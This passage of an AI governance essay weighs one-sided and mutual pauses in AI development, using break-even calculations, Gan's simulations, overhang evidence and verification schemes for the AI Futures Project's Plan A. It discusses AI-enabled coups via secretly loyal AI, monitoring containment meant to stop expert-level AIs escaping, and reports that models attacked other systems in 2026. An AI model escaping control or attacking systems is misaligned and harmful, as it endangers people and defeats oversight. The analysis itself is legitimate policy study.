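The break-even formula gives the present leader's future a value of 1 if its AI is aligned. That may be too generous, because aligned AI could also help someone seize power in a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him personally. A company's executives could build secret loyalties into AI that the government later relies on. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

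Courts, elections and a free press make this harder in the United States than in China, which is a reason to keep v below 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the moral case for an American victory depends on the judgment that democracies are substantially less likely to misuse the power AI would give them.

But the risk at home still makes the lead less valuable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the American lead ends in a dictatorship worth nothing. The American future is then worth 80% as much as a perfect one, so a Chinese-led future worth half as much as a perfect American one is worth about 63% as much as the American future with this risk. With p at 20%, this raises the baseline break-even probability from 8% to about 10%.

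### Is dictatorship better than extinction?

Philosophers argued about this during the Cold War. In 1958 Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated whether communist rule of the whole world would be worse than a nuclear war that might end humanity. Russell thought extinction was worse, because tyrannies eventually change or fall and extinction is final. Hook replied that survival isn't always worth having, and that he would rather risk a war than submit.

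If Russell is right, v should be well above zero. A century of dictatorship would be terrible, but humanity might then have many thousands of better years. His argument fails if AI can keep a tyranny in power forever. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, because in both cases humanity loses almost everything good it could have achieved. Under a permanent tyranny, v would therefore be close to zero.

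Caplan goes further and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make v negative. But most people living under dictatorships today would presumably rather be alive. A negative v requires a regime so cruel that a large share of its subjects would rather not be.

A permanent world tyranny is only one possible result of a Chinese lead, so v has to be an average. Someone might agree with Caplan and value such a tyranny at −1, as far below extinction as a good future is above it. If that person thinks a Chinese lead has a 20% chance of leading to that tyranny and an 80% chance of leading to a future worth 0.9, v is 0.52, almost exactly the baseline value.

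These are the break-even probabilities for different values of v and p′ when p is 20% and the other numbers stay at baseline:

| Value of a rival-led future (v) | p′ = 20% | p′ = 30% (baseline) | p′ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| −0.5 | 3% | 3% | 4% |

With p′ at its baseline, someone who considers a rival's rule only somewhat worse, valuing it at 0.9, can accept more than twice the chance of losing the lead as someone who values it at 0.5. Lowering v from zero to −0.5 makes much less difference because the break-even probability is already low. The likelihood that a Chinese lead would produce a permanent dictatorship therefore matters more to a decision about a pause than whether such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction.

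The value of v also determines how much a rival's carelessness matters. When v is 0.9, raising p′ from 20% to 50% cuts the break-even probability from 33% to 10%. When v is zero, the same increase changes nothing, because the rival's success would be worth no more than its failure. When v is −0.5, a careless rival is slightly preferable to a careful one, because a catastrophe would prevent the dictatorship. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led future would be worthless therefore can't also use China's poor safety record as an argument against a pause.

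## How much faster AI would advance after a pause

The baseline case sets h, the risk that faster progress adds once a pause ends, at one percentage point. Estimating h means working out how much faster AI would advance and how much danger the extra speed would cause.

### Two ways progress could restart

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause makes every later capability arrive a year late. In the other, developers quickly reach the point where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between these cases, but doesn't know where.

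How fast AI advances after a pause also determines how much of its lead a paused leader loses. If progress resumes at its old rate after a one-year pause, the leader loses the full year and there is no overhang. If progress jumps and makes up the full year soon after the restart, the overhang is as large as it can be, but the leader regains the lost time. Belrose warns of both a sudden jump and a lost lead, and both can happen to some degree. But the bigger the jump, the less ground the leader loses for good, unless a rival uses its time in front to make its lead permanent.

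Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on whether companies keep building data centres. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that AI is a major market for the chips it runs on, so a pause would probably slow investment in them. But in spring 2026 people wanted to use more AI than the existing chips could run. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, Anthropic had begun limiting access at busy times, and the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by about 30% since November. This demand would remain if training stopped, so chip production would probably continue through a short pause. In a long one, investors who were betting on better models might withdraw.

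If a pause limits only the size of training runs, researchers can go on finding more efficient methods, which add to the jump after the pause. A ban on all capability research would prevent that. Either kind of pause also interrupts the ways AI progress speeds itself up, such as new models that help with research or earn money to pay for it. AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each step, so a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and buying chips wouldn't give them that experience.

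A company also has to obtain the computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top American developers together probably used less than half. They could therefore rent or buy much more from others. Building more takes longer, since the largest data centres typically take several years to build and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. These delays limit growth after a restart, but a company could immediately use any data centres it had finished during the pause.

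This spare capacity weakens the argument that carrying on now would make later progress more gradual. Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, points out that larger training runs today have that effect only if companies reach their spending limit before they build dangerous AI. If they build dangerous AI first, they still have plenty of room to increase spending suddenly, and avoiding a pause mainly brings the danger closer.

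Finally, a jump requires the restrictions to end suddenly. AI Impacts suggests this could happen if a law expired, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened the government. Often some restrictions remain after a pause, as when strict guidelines replaced the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But a one-sided pause could well end abruptly, because the leader would want to restart at full speed as soon as a rival came close.

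### A year's pause for five months' delay

Gan's model, in which computing power doubles every six months, falls between the two extremes. The speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. Computing power quadruples during a 12-month pause, so the leader's research then runs twice as fast as it would have at the same capability before the pause.

Without a pause, the stretch from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. If the leader pauses for d months at the beginning, the time it needs after restarting is:

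12 × log₂[1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) / 2^(d/12)]

For a 12-month pause, this comes to 11.2 months. The leader finishes 23.2 months after the pause began, instead of 18, so a year's pause delays the end of the stretch by only about five months. The formula gives these results for other pauses:

| Length of pause | Time needed after restarting | Delay at the end | Time to cover what would have been the last 3 months |
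|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None | 3 months |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 0.8 months |

The last column matters most for safety, because Gan places three-quarters of the danger in those final three months. The speed-up is smaller there than at the restart, because computing power would have kept growing without a pause too. After a 12-month pause, for example, research starts out twice as fast as it would have been at the same capability, but it is only about a third faster by the end of the stretch.

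These results depend heavily on two assumptions. Gan assumes that a pause would not slow the growth of computing power, although it might discourage investment. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the stretch would still take 18 months once research resumed, so the delay would be the full year. He also assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. If research sped up in direct proportion to computing power, a year's pause would delay the end of the stretch by less than three months.

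### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which something external stopped progress while a key input kept improving, and progress then sped up. It searched several hundred graphs from 21 of its own case studies and a database with 135 entries.

The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also led engineers to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again.

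Other candidates fit less well. Optical cable capacity stalled and then caught up with its earlier trend, but the cause was technical, because the next generation needed three changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while production methods presumably improved elsewhere. But Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. AI Impacts concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than catch up with its earlier trend.

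A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington naval treaty restricted battleships until 1936, and by the commenter's count American aircraft carrier strength then grew about eightfold during World War II. The article's author found the naval data too unreliable to use. Another commenter pointed out that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty.

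The search provides limited evidence about what happens after a pause, because most of its several hundred graphs show technologies that nobody paused. The best match did speed up, but only briefly. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. The precedents are a reason to doubt a complete catch-up, but they are little evidence for or against a partial speed-up like the one in Gan's model.

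### Could the speed-up outweigh the delay?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 post, argues that we should assume the direct effect of a pause, delaying dangerous AI, matters more than second-order effects such as overhang unless there is good evidence otherwise. A pause would reduce spending on chip research, factories and software tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missed work would have to be done in sequence afterwards, so companies couldn't do it all at once by spending more.

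Some people think safety researchers learn most in the last couple of years before superintelligence, when models are strongest. On that view, a pause could make things worse only if companies used up the overhang within months, which the post calls unlikely.

Researchers could lose a lot of this time even without an instant jump. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause gives them an extra year with the paused models, but the faster restart then takes away 6.8 months with improving ones. They still gain about five months overall, but if they learn more than about 1.8 times as much per month with improving models as with paused ones, they end up knowing less than without a pause.

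If safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists, as Bostrom assumes, the difference is much larger than that, and an early pause could easily remove more useful research time than it adds. This is less of a problem for a late pause, because researchers already have advanced models to study while they wait. Whether the delay or the faster progress afterwards has the larger effect may therefore depend on when the pause begins.

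### When pausing software speeds up what follows

A pause could also backfire if it holds back software while computing power keeps growing. Suppose AI starts to improve very rapidly once it can do most AI research itself, and that reaching this point takes some combination of computing power and efficient software. After such a pause, companies would reach this point later, with more chips and worse software.

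The AI would then have more easy software improvements left to find, and more computing power to find them with. Developers who use 100 times as much computing power for training typically build a model about ten times as large and train it on about ten times as much data. Each copy of the larger model takes about ten times as much computing power to run, so after training, the data centre can run about ten times as many copies as a data centre with a hundredth of the computing power could run of the smaller model. These copies could work on improving the software, so progress might be much faster than if software and computing power had advanced together.

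The danger depends on the pause stopping progress in software but not in chips. A pause that only limits the size of training runs could instead slow later advances, because researchers would use the time to make software more efficient, leaving fewer improvements for AI to find. The danger also depends on timing, because a pause that begins after AI already does most AI research can't change how much computing power companies had when they reached that point.

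The argument therefore applies best to an early ban on capability research that leaves chip production alone. Even then, it is only a reason to expect faster progress after the pause. It can't show that the pause increases total risk, because it doesn't account for whatever safety researchers achieve while the pause lasts.

### How faster progress becomes added risk

Faster progress isn't always more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain capability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes.

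If step hazard and state hazard were the only dangers, advancing faster would leave step hazard unchanged and reduce the time for state hazard to build up. Speed itself would add risk only if doubling it more than doubled the danger in each month.

Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. The knowledge researchers gain during a pause remains useful afterwards, but the head start it gives them shrinks. In Gan's example, when AI development resumes, they are a year ahead of where they would have been without the pause. By the time AI surpasses human scientists, which is when extra safety knowledge matters most, they are only about five months ahead.

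In a rough calculation for the baseline case, with p at 20%, a year's pause without overhang removes five percentage points of risk. If safety knowledge grows steadily and the danger is concentrated as Gan assumes, the faster restart adds back about two of those points. But Gan also assumes that half the danger is state hazard, so the shorter exposure would cancel almost all of that two-point loss, leaving h close to zero.

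That cancellation happens only if the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists, perhaps because the first such system protects people against the others. If dangerous models stay in use after that, reaching that point sooner doesn't shorten the time people are exposed to them, and h would be about two points.

Speed could also add risk if people need a minimum amount of time to react. Anthropic's check of its training environments in April 2026, for example, took about a month. After a 12-month pause in Gan's model, the most dangerous part of the stretch would last about nine weeks, long enough for one such check. After a 36-month pause it would last less than four weeks, so it could end before the check was complete. Governments and outside auditors would probably need longer than a month. So h could be small for short pauses and rise steeply for long ones, unless something limits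 the speed of the restart.

With p at 20% and the other values at their baseline, the break-even probability changes with h as follows:

| Risk added by faster progress (h) | Break-even probability q* |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 10% |
| 1 point (baseline) | 8% |
| 2 points | 6% |
| 3 points | 4% |
| 4 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 0% |

Overhang alone would cancel the benefit of this pause only if it raised the remaining risk from 15% to 20%. Lost research time accounts for at most about two of those five points, so the rest would have to come from the speed of progress itself. This seems unlikely for a year's pause if Gan is roughly right about how much research speeds up, but easier to imagine for a pause of several years. An h below five points still matters, because if it rises from one point to three, the chance of losing the lead that is worth accepting falls by half.

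### Making the restart slower

Governments could prevent most of the overhang by limiting chip production during the pause. The ten-year proposal of October 2026 relies on a few suppliers that would be hard to replace. According to Mint, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines and depends on a single German company for their mirrors. *AI breakout time* notes that sales of $400 million machines are much easier to trace than sales worth $40,000.

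Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the replacement chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. People could therefore have more computing power for using AI without adding to the overhang. Limiting chips would also help a treaty last, because a country can break out of it faster as computing power grows. But the older chips could still train models until governments phased them out, and a short pause might end before then.

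Governments could instead let computing power build up and restrict how companies use it after the pause. AI Impacts suggests a gradually rising ceiling on the size of training runs, and Gloor suggests that a commission of experts could authorise larger runs if it judged them safe and important.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calculates how strict such a limit would need to be. If a company normally spends half its computing power on capability research and has four times as much computing power after a year's pause, it could restart with only an eighth going to that research. It would then advance exactly as fast as it would have without the pause, but a year later. The three-eighths freed by the limit could go to safety research, so the extra chips would make AI safer instead of speeding it up.

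After a two-year pause, the same calculation gives a limit on capability research of about 3% of computing power. The longer the pause, the tighter the limit has to be, and the more a company can gain by breaking it. Governments would therefore have to keep monitoring companies long after the pause ended.

Both remedies work better in a mutual pause than in a one-sided one. A company that pauses alone can't stop chip production worldwide, and a leader that restarts because a rival is about to overtake it will want to use all the computing power it has. The overhang might then help it regain the lead, but safety researchers would have less time when the models were most dangerous.

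## What models of one-sided and mutual pauses find

During a pause, safety researchers gain time, but rivals catch up and computing power accumulates. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulates these effects together. The simulation covers a leading country and a follower from when AI can do all the programming for AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leader takes 18 months to get there.

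### How Gan's model works

The leader divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Its progress depends on how much goes to capability research and on how good its AI already is:

Speed of progress = productivity of current AI × √(computing power used for capability research)

Because AI helps improve itself, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to reach the midpoint of Gan's capability scale and only three more to reach the top.

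Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes AI less dangerous at every later level. At any moment, the danger of a catastrophe is:

Danger per month = (danger from AI in use + danger from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

While it lasts, a pause removes the danger from new advances, but not the danger from AI that people already use. A year of safety research at the normal pace adds roughly one unit to S, and each unit cuts the danger to about 37% of its previous level. A 1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 11% over a year.

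The follower starts six months behind and never pauses. Each month it learns half as much about safety as the leader does at its normal pace, and it can cause a catastrophe even while it is behind.

These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project and Gan, not measurements, so his results are more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for forecasting what would happen.

### One-sided pauses

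If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. The follower races in every row of this table. The two columns on the right show whose AI causes the catastrophe, and some totals are off by a point because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the freed computing power for safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
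| Pauses for 12 months and uses all its computing power for customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Races, but raises the safety share of computing power from 5% to 25% | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Limits capability research to 5% throughout and spends 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Observes a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

The 12-month pause lowers risk by 51 percentage points if the leader moves its capability computing to safety, but by only nine if it moves everything to customers. Safety research runs at more than twice its usual speed in the first case and at half speed in the second. A year at the faster speed adds about 2.2 units of knowledge, which cuts the danger at every later level to about 11% of what it would have been, though the faster restart offsets some of this benefit.

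The leader can also lower the risk considerably without slowing down. If it takes computing power from customers to raise the safety share to 25%, the risk falls by 23 points and the follower gets no closer. A company would lose revenue by doing this, because the customers' share would fall from 45% to 25%. But anyone who defends the pause on Gan's numbers should compare it with this alternative as well as with an ordinary race. The pause lowers the risk by 28 points more than the alternative does.

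### Rules that slow the leader too late

The limit on risk and the older-models rule are two of the measures the AI Futures Project suggests for the United States. In Gan's model, if there is no rival, the limit lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule lowers it to 68%. If a rival keeps racing, both measures make a catastrophe more likely than having no rule.

A limit on monthly danger does harm because it hardly restricts weak AI but slows the leader once its models become dangerous. The leader then spends longer at the most dangerous levels, and the follower has time to nearly match the leader's capability while knowing less about safety. Under the limit, the follower's share of the risk rises from 13 points to 47.

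The leader stays ahead throughout, so q would be zero in the break-even formula, although at one point the follower could catch up within about six weeks if the leader halted. The formula counts a rival's catastrophe only after the rival takes the lead, so it would miss most of this harm unless the estimate of r included it. To include it, r would have to be negative for these two rules.

Fixing the shares of computing power works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. If the leader devotes 5% to capability research and 25% to safety, the risk is 41%, most of it from the follower. Slowing down much further raises the risk. With 0.85% for capability research, roughly the minimum that keeps the leader ahead, the leader takes 47 months to finish and the risk is 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

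Gan's results suggest that the AI Futures Project should keep fixed shares instead of moving on to a limit on risk, at least while China races. But Gan's limit stays in force however close the follower comes, while the AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China came too close, which might reduce the harm.

### If finishing first doesn't end the danger

Most of these results depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world from the other's. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the risk is 99% when both race and 94% after the leader's 12-month pause. The pause then removes about a twentieth of the risk, compared with almost two-thirds under Gan's assumption.

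The pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 99% to 94%. Those figures understate its effect, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises sixfold, from 1% to 6%. But most of the remaining danger comes from a country that hasn't paused or done the extra safety research.

Improving the follower's safety research helps much more. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, the same pause leaves a risk of 62%. If the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47%. When both countries race, the risk is 94% in either case. A leader that pauses therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety findings, even if it distrusts its rival.

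The winner could protect everyone only if AI gave it enough power, for example to disable the rival's project, persuade the rival to stop or build effective defences against misaligned AI. People who doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others have less reason to fear losing the lead. But they also have less reason to expect that a careful leader could stop a reckless follower, which weakens the case for a one-sided pause.

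### A slower takeoff, a lower risk and who leads

If the leader needs 36 months instead of 18, the risk is 87% when both race. The leader's best pause still lasts about 12 months, but it starts almost 15 months into the period instead of at the beginning, and it lowers the risk to 49%. This gives some support to pausing late. Thirty-six months is slow compared with the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period, which range from nine to 18 months.

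Gan also considers a lower-risk case, in which the leader alone has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. The risk is 28% if the follower races too. If every danger in the model shrank by the same factor and safety research remained as productive, a 12-month pause would lower the risk to about 7%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 51. If finishing first didn't end the danger, the same calculation would give roughly 60% for a race and 44% after the pause.

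The simulations count catastrophes but don't track who leads the world if there isn't one. To judge a pause, we also need v, the value of a future led by the rival. If we take Gan's 80% as p and his 29% as the risk that remains after the pause, we don't need to add h, because the 29% already includes the faster restart. The pause then raises expected value from 0.20 to 0.71 if the leader keeps its lead. Even if a future led by the rival is worth nothing, the pause is better as long as the chance of losing the lead is below about 72%. Using the baseline value of 0.5 for v, and a rival ten points more likely to cause a catastrophe than the leader would be without a pause, raises that threshold only to 77%.

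v matters more when the risk is lower. If a pause reduces the risk from 28% to 7%, the threshold is about 23% for someone who considers the rival's future worthless and 34% with the baseline assumptions about the rival. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up, so a leader that had overestimated that time by even a month or two could fall behind.

### When both countries pause

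A mutual pause of 12 months lowers the risk to 27%, hardly better than the 29% that the leader achieves by pausing alone. But a mutual pause can last longer without letting the follower overtake. The risk falls to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36, while another year lowers it only to 1.5%. With the slower takeoff, the risk is 26% after 24 months and 10% after 36.

These figures also assume that the danger ends once one country gets through the dangerous period. Without that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79%, because the second country still has to get through the dangerous period with less safety knowledge. An agreement that commits both countries to equally good safety research would lower the risk. Even if the danger ends when the first country gets through, the agreement cuts the risk left by a 24-month pause by 39%.

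### The agreement clock

All of these results assume that neither country cheats, and cheating becomes more tempting as the pause goes on. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, though nobody uses it for capability research. A follower that secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that waits a year needs only 8.6 months. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

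Gan uses a simple game to work out when an agreement stops being worth keeping. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own work, and both get 1.0.

Cheating has a higher expected value than complying unless the chance of discovery is at least 32%. At 32%, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. A country that cheats at that level of monitoring still has a 68% chance of going undetected.

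As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors need to find violations faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
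| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay it. Gan calls this limit the agreement clock.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. Cooperation lasts until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much, but the agreement can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much. With a two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting, cooperation ends in month 10.9. If the agreement also requires matching safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5.

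A stronger rival makes an agreement harder. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it then costs more than either country would pay, unless monitoring becomes much cheaper. Limiting the supply of chips would make the follower's catch-up time shrink more slowly during a pause. If computing power stopped growing, that time would stay the same throughout the pause, at more than 12 months.

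Gan invented the game's payoffs for illustration, using a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race, compared with 80% in his simulations. If governments believed the 80% figure, they would have more to gain from cooperating, but an agreement would be harder to enforce. A leader that caught its rival cheating might prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would probably lead to disaster. The rival would then have little reason to fear being caught. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when a race is survivable enough. On these figures, an agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

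In the lower-risk case, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation reduces the danger too little to justify much monitoring. The agreement would fail almost immediately, or after about five months if monitoring cost half as much.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A needs an agreement that lasts far longer than 18.9 months. The project recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029 and halt frontier research for a couple of years. In the early 2030s they start training stronger AI again, under a ceiling that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

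During the pause, huge numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment inside data centres designed to prevent their escape. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, other AIs watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how each country would check on the other. Together they would control the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres open to the other side's inspectors. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. China might agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

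Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. But a cheat in his example can use its whole research programme, while a country that cheated on Plan A could secretly use only the chips it had hidden. If those were 1.5% of its total, its research would run at about an eighth of the usual speed by Gan's square-root rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

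Other features of Plan A would shorten the time the agreement could last. The two countries would pause at the same level of capability, so neither would have a lead to protect it. Gan finds that an agreement between equals lasts only until month 12.4 if a 12-month head start is decisive, and can't begin at all if a six-month head start is enough. The pause would also begin when AI is already very good at research, so each hidden chip would produce faster progress than at the start of Gan's period. Whether the agreement could last five years therefore depends mostly on whether inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

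A country could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips. The other country would know at once and could respond, but by then both would have much more computing power than when the pause began. One contributor to the plan says, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that he would rather restrict the supply of computing power and let research on better methods continue. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also slow Gan's clock, unless better methods made up for the missing chips.

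A reader objected that Plan A does too little to stop research that might find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The plan tries to slow that research but doesn't ban researchers from sharing ideas. The group thinks a ban might make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. It also offers a longer alternative, Plan S, and says this might even be better than Plan A. One version of Plan S would try to gain more than 25 years.

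In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander favors a fairly short pause because he expects an AI agreement to collapse eventually. He points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. He therefore wants both signatories to get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

### When greater danger discourages a race

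It seems natural that countries would slow down if they thought a catastrophe was likely enough or bad enough. Whether they do so in a model depends on what happens to the danger when only one side holds back:

| Model | If one side holds back | If the danger is greater |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The danger falls if the leader holds back | Restraint is more likely |
| Roussel and colleagues | The danger falls if that side still wins | Restraint is more likely |
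| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The danger stays the same, because the rival launches anyway | The race continues |

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that care only about profit. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their future profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader does better to stop and wait for safety to catch up, even without a law or an agreement. At risk levels in between, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so they might both race or both hold back.

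Faster safety progress and greater concern for future profits both make restraint more likely. But even if safety improves almost as fast as AI possibly can, the companies may still race because each expects the other to. Restraint is also harder when companies can hide their progress, because one can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But they assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the companies do, so a pause in their model only gives safety time to catch up. In Gan's model, by contrast, most of the benefit of a one-sided pause comes from moving computing power to safety.

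Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose once whether to pause or race. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both know fairly precisely what it takes to build superintelligence. The model's formulas then imply that each country should pause when its rival pauses if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad, each should pause even when its rival races.

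In the break-even formula, these thresholds correspond to a v of about 0.61 and 0.90. If both countries put v below 0.61, both race. If both put it between the two values, they might both pause or both race, depending on trust.

When one country is ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it has no other chance. If neither country knows whether anyone can build superintelligence, a sprint is less likely to succeed, and pausing becomes attractive even if a catastrophe would be less severe. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh, who study uncertainty about what a rival has already built.

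### When greater danger makes no difference

David Tan, who works on finance, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He supposes that two equal rivals are close to launching AGI and that each expects the other to launch if it waits. Let π be the probability that the AI is aligned, V the prize for the winner, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of launching. If the loser gets nothing, the choices are worth:

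Launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

Launching first is better whenever πV is greater than I. The harm from a catastrophe, D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so a larger D doesn't change the decision. Countries can therefore launch even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region", which grows as D increases.

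Greater danger can even speed up the race. Suppose two rival countries each think their own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and the other's only 70%. At least one of them must be wrong, but each would expect launching first to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more that reduction is worth to them.

The result depends on the rival being ready to launch at the same time. A leader several months ahead can instead wait, make its AI safer and still launch first, as in Gan's one-sided pause. Tan's argument therefore applies best when the two sides are almost level, or at the end of a pause that has used up the lead.

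Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their models attacked other systems, but this is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the pauses were short and neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed AI development in response.

In both Tan's model and that of Roussel and colleagues, countries race less when winning is worth less. In Tan's model, there is no reason to launch first if the loser receives half the benefits of AGI. A believable promise to share the benefits might therefore do more to stop a race than further warnings about extinction. Tan also suggests making developers liable for catastrophes, which would raise the cost of an unsafe launch.

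### Choosing a strategy by timeline and difficulty

Which of these situations arises depends partly on how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to align. SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, use these two factors to compare three strategies:

- **Cooperative development.** Several developers build AI under common rules and use it to strengthen defences, such as cybersecurity, before dangerous AI spreads.
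- **Strategic advantage.** One country or a close alliance tries to build aligned AI before anyone else.
- **A global moratorium.** Countries together stop or greatly slow AI development above a certain level.

Cooperative development does best when alignment is easy and advanced AI is many years away. If advanced AI is less than about five years away, the pressure to race is too strong for cooperation to work, and seeking an advantage looks better as long as alignment is easy or moderately hard. If alignment needs fundamentally new methods, racing to build AI first won't solve the problem. A moratorium is then the only workable choice, unless advanced AI is more than 20 years away, in which case cooperative development might solve even hard problems.

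This ranking fits the break-even formula fairly well. If alignment is very hard, p is high and a short pause removes little of the risk, so only a long pause that rivals also observe is likely to help. If alignment is easy, p is low and even a small chance of losing the lead can outweigh the benefit of pausing.

But SammyDMartin and his co-authors rank the three strategies as if all were feasible and the difficulty of alignment were known. They think a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about. They accept that it would look better if they allowed for uncertainty about alignment, because misalignment could do far more harm than a successful moratorium would. They still worry that a moratorium might only partly succeed, in which case a country could stop, lose its lead and then face a misaligned AI built by someone else, without the defences it might have developed in the meantime.

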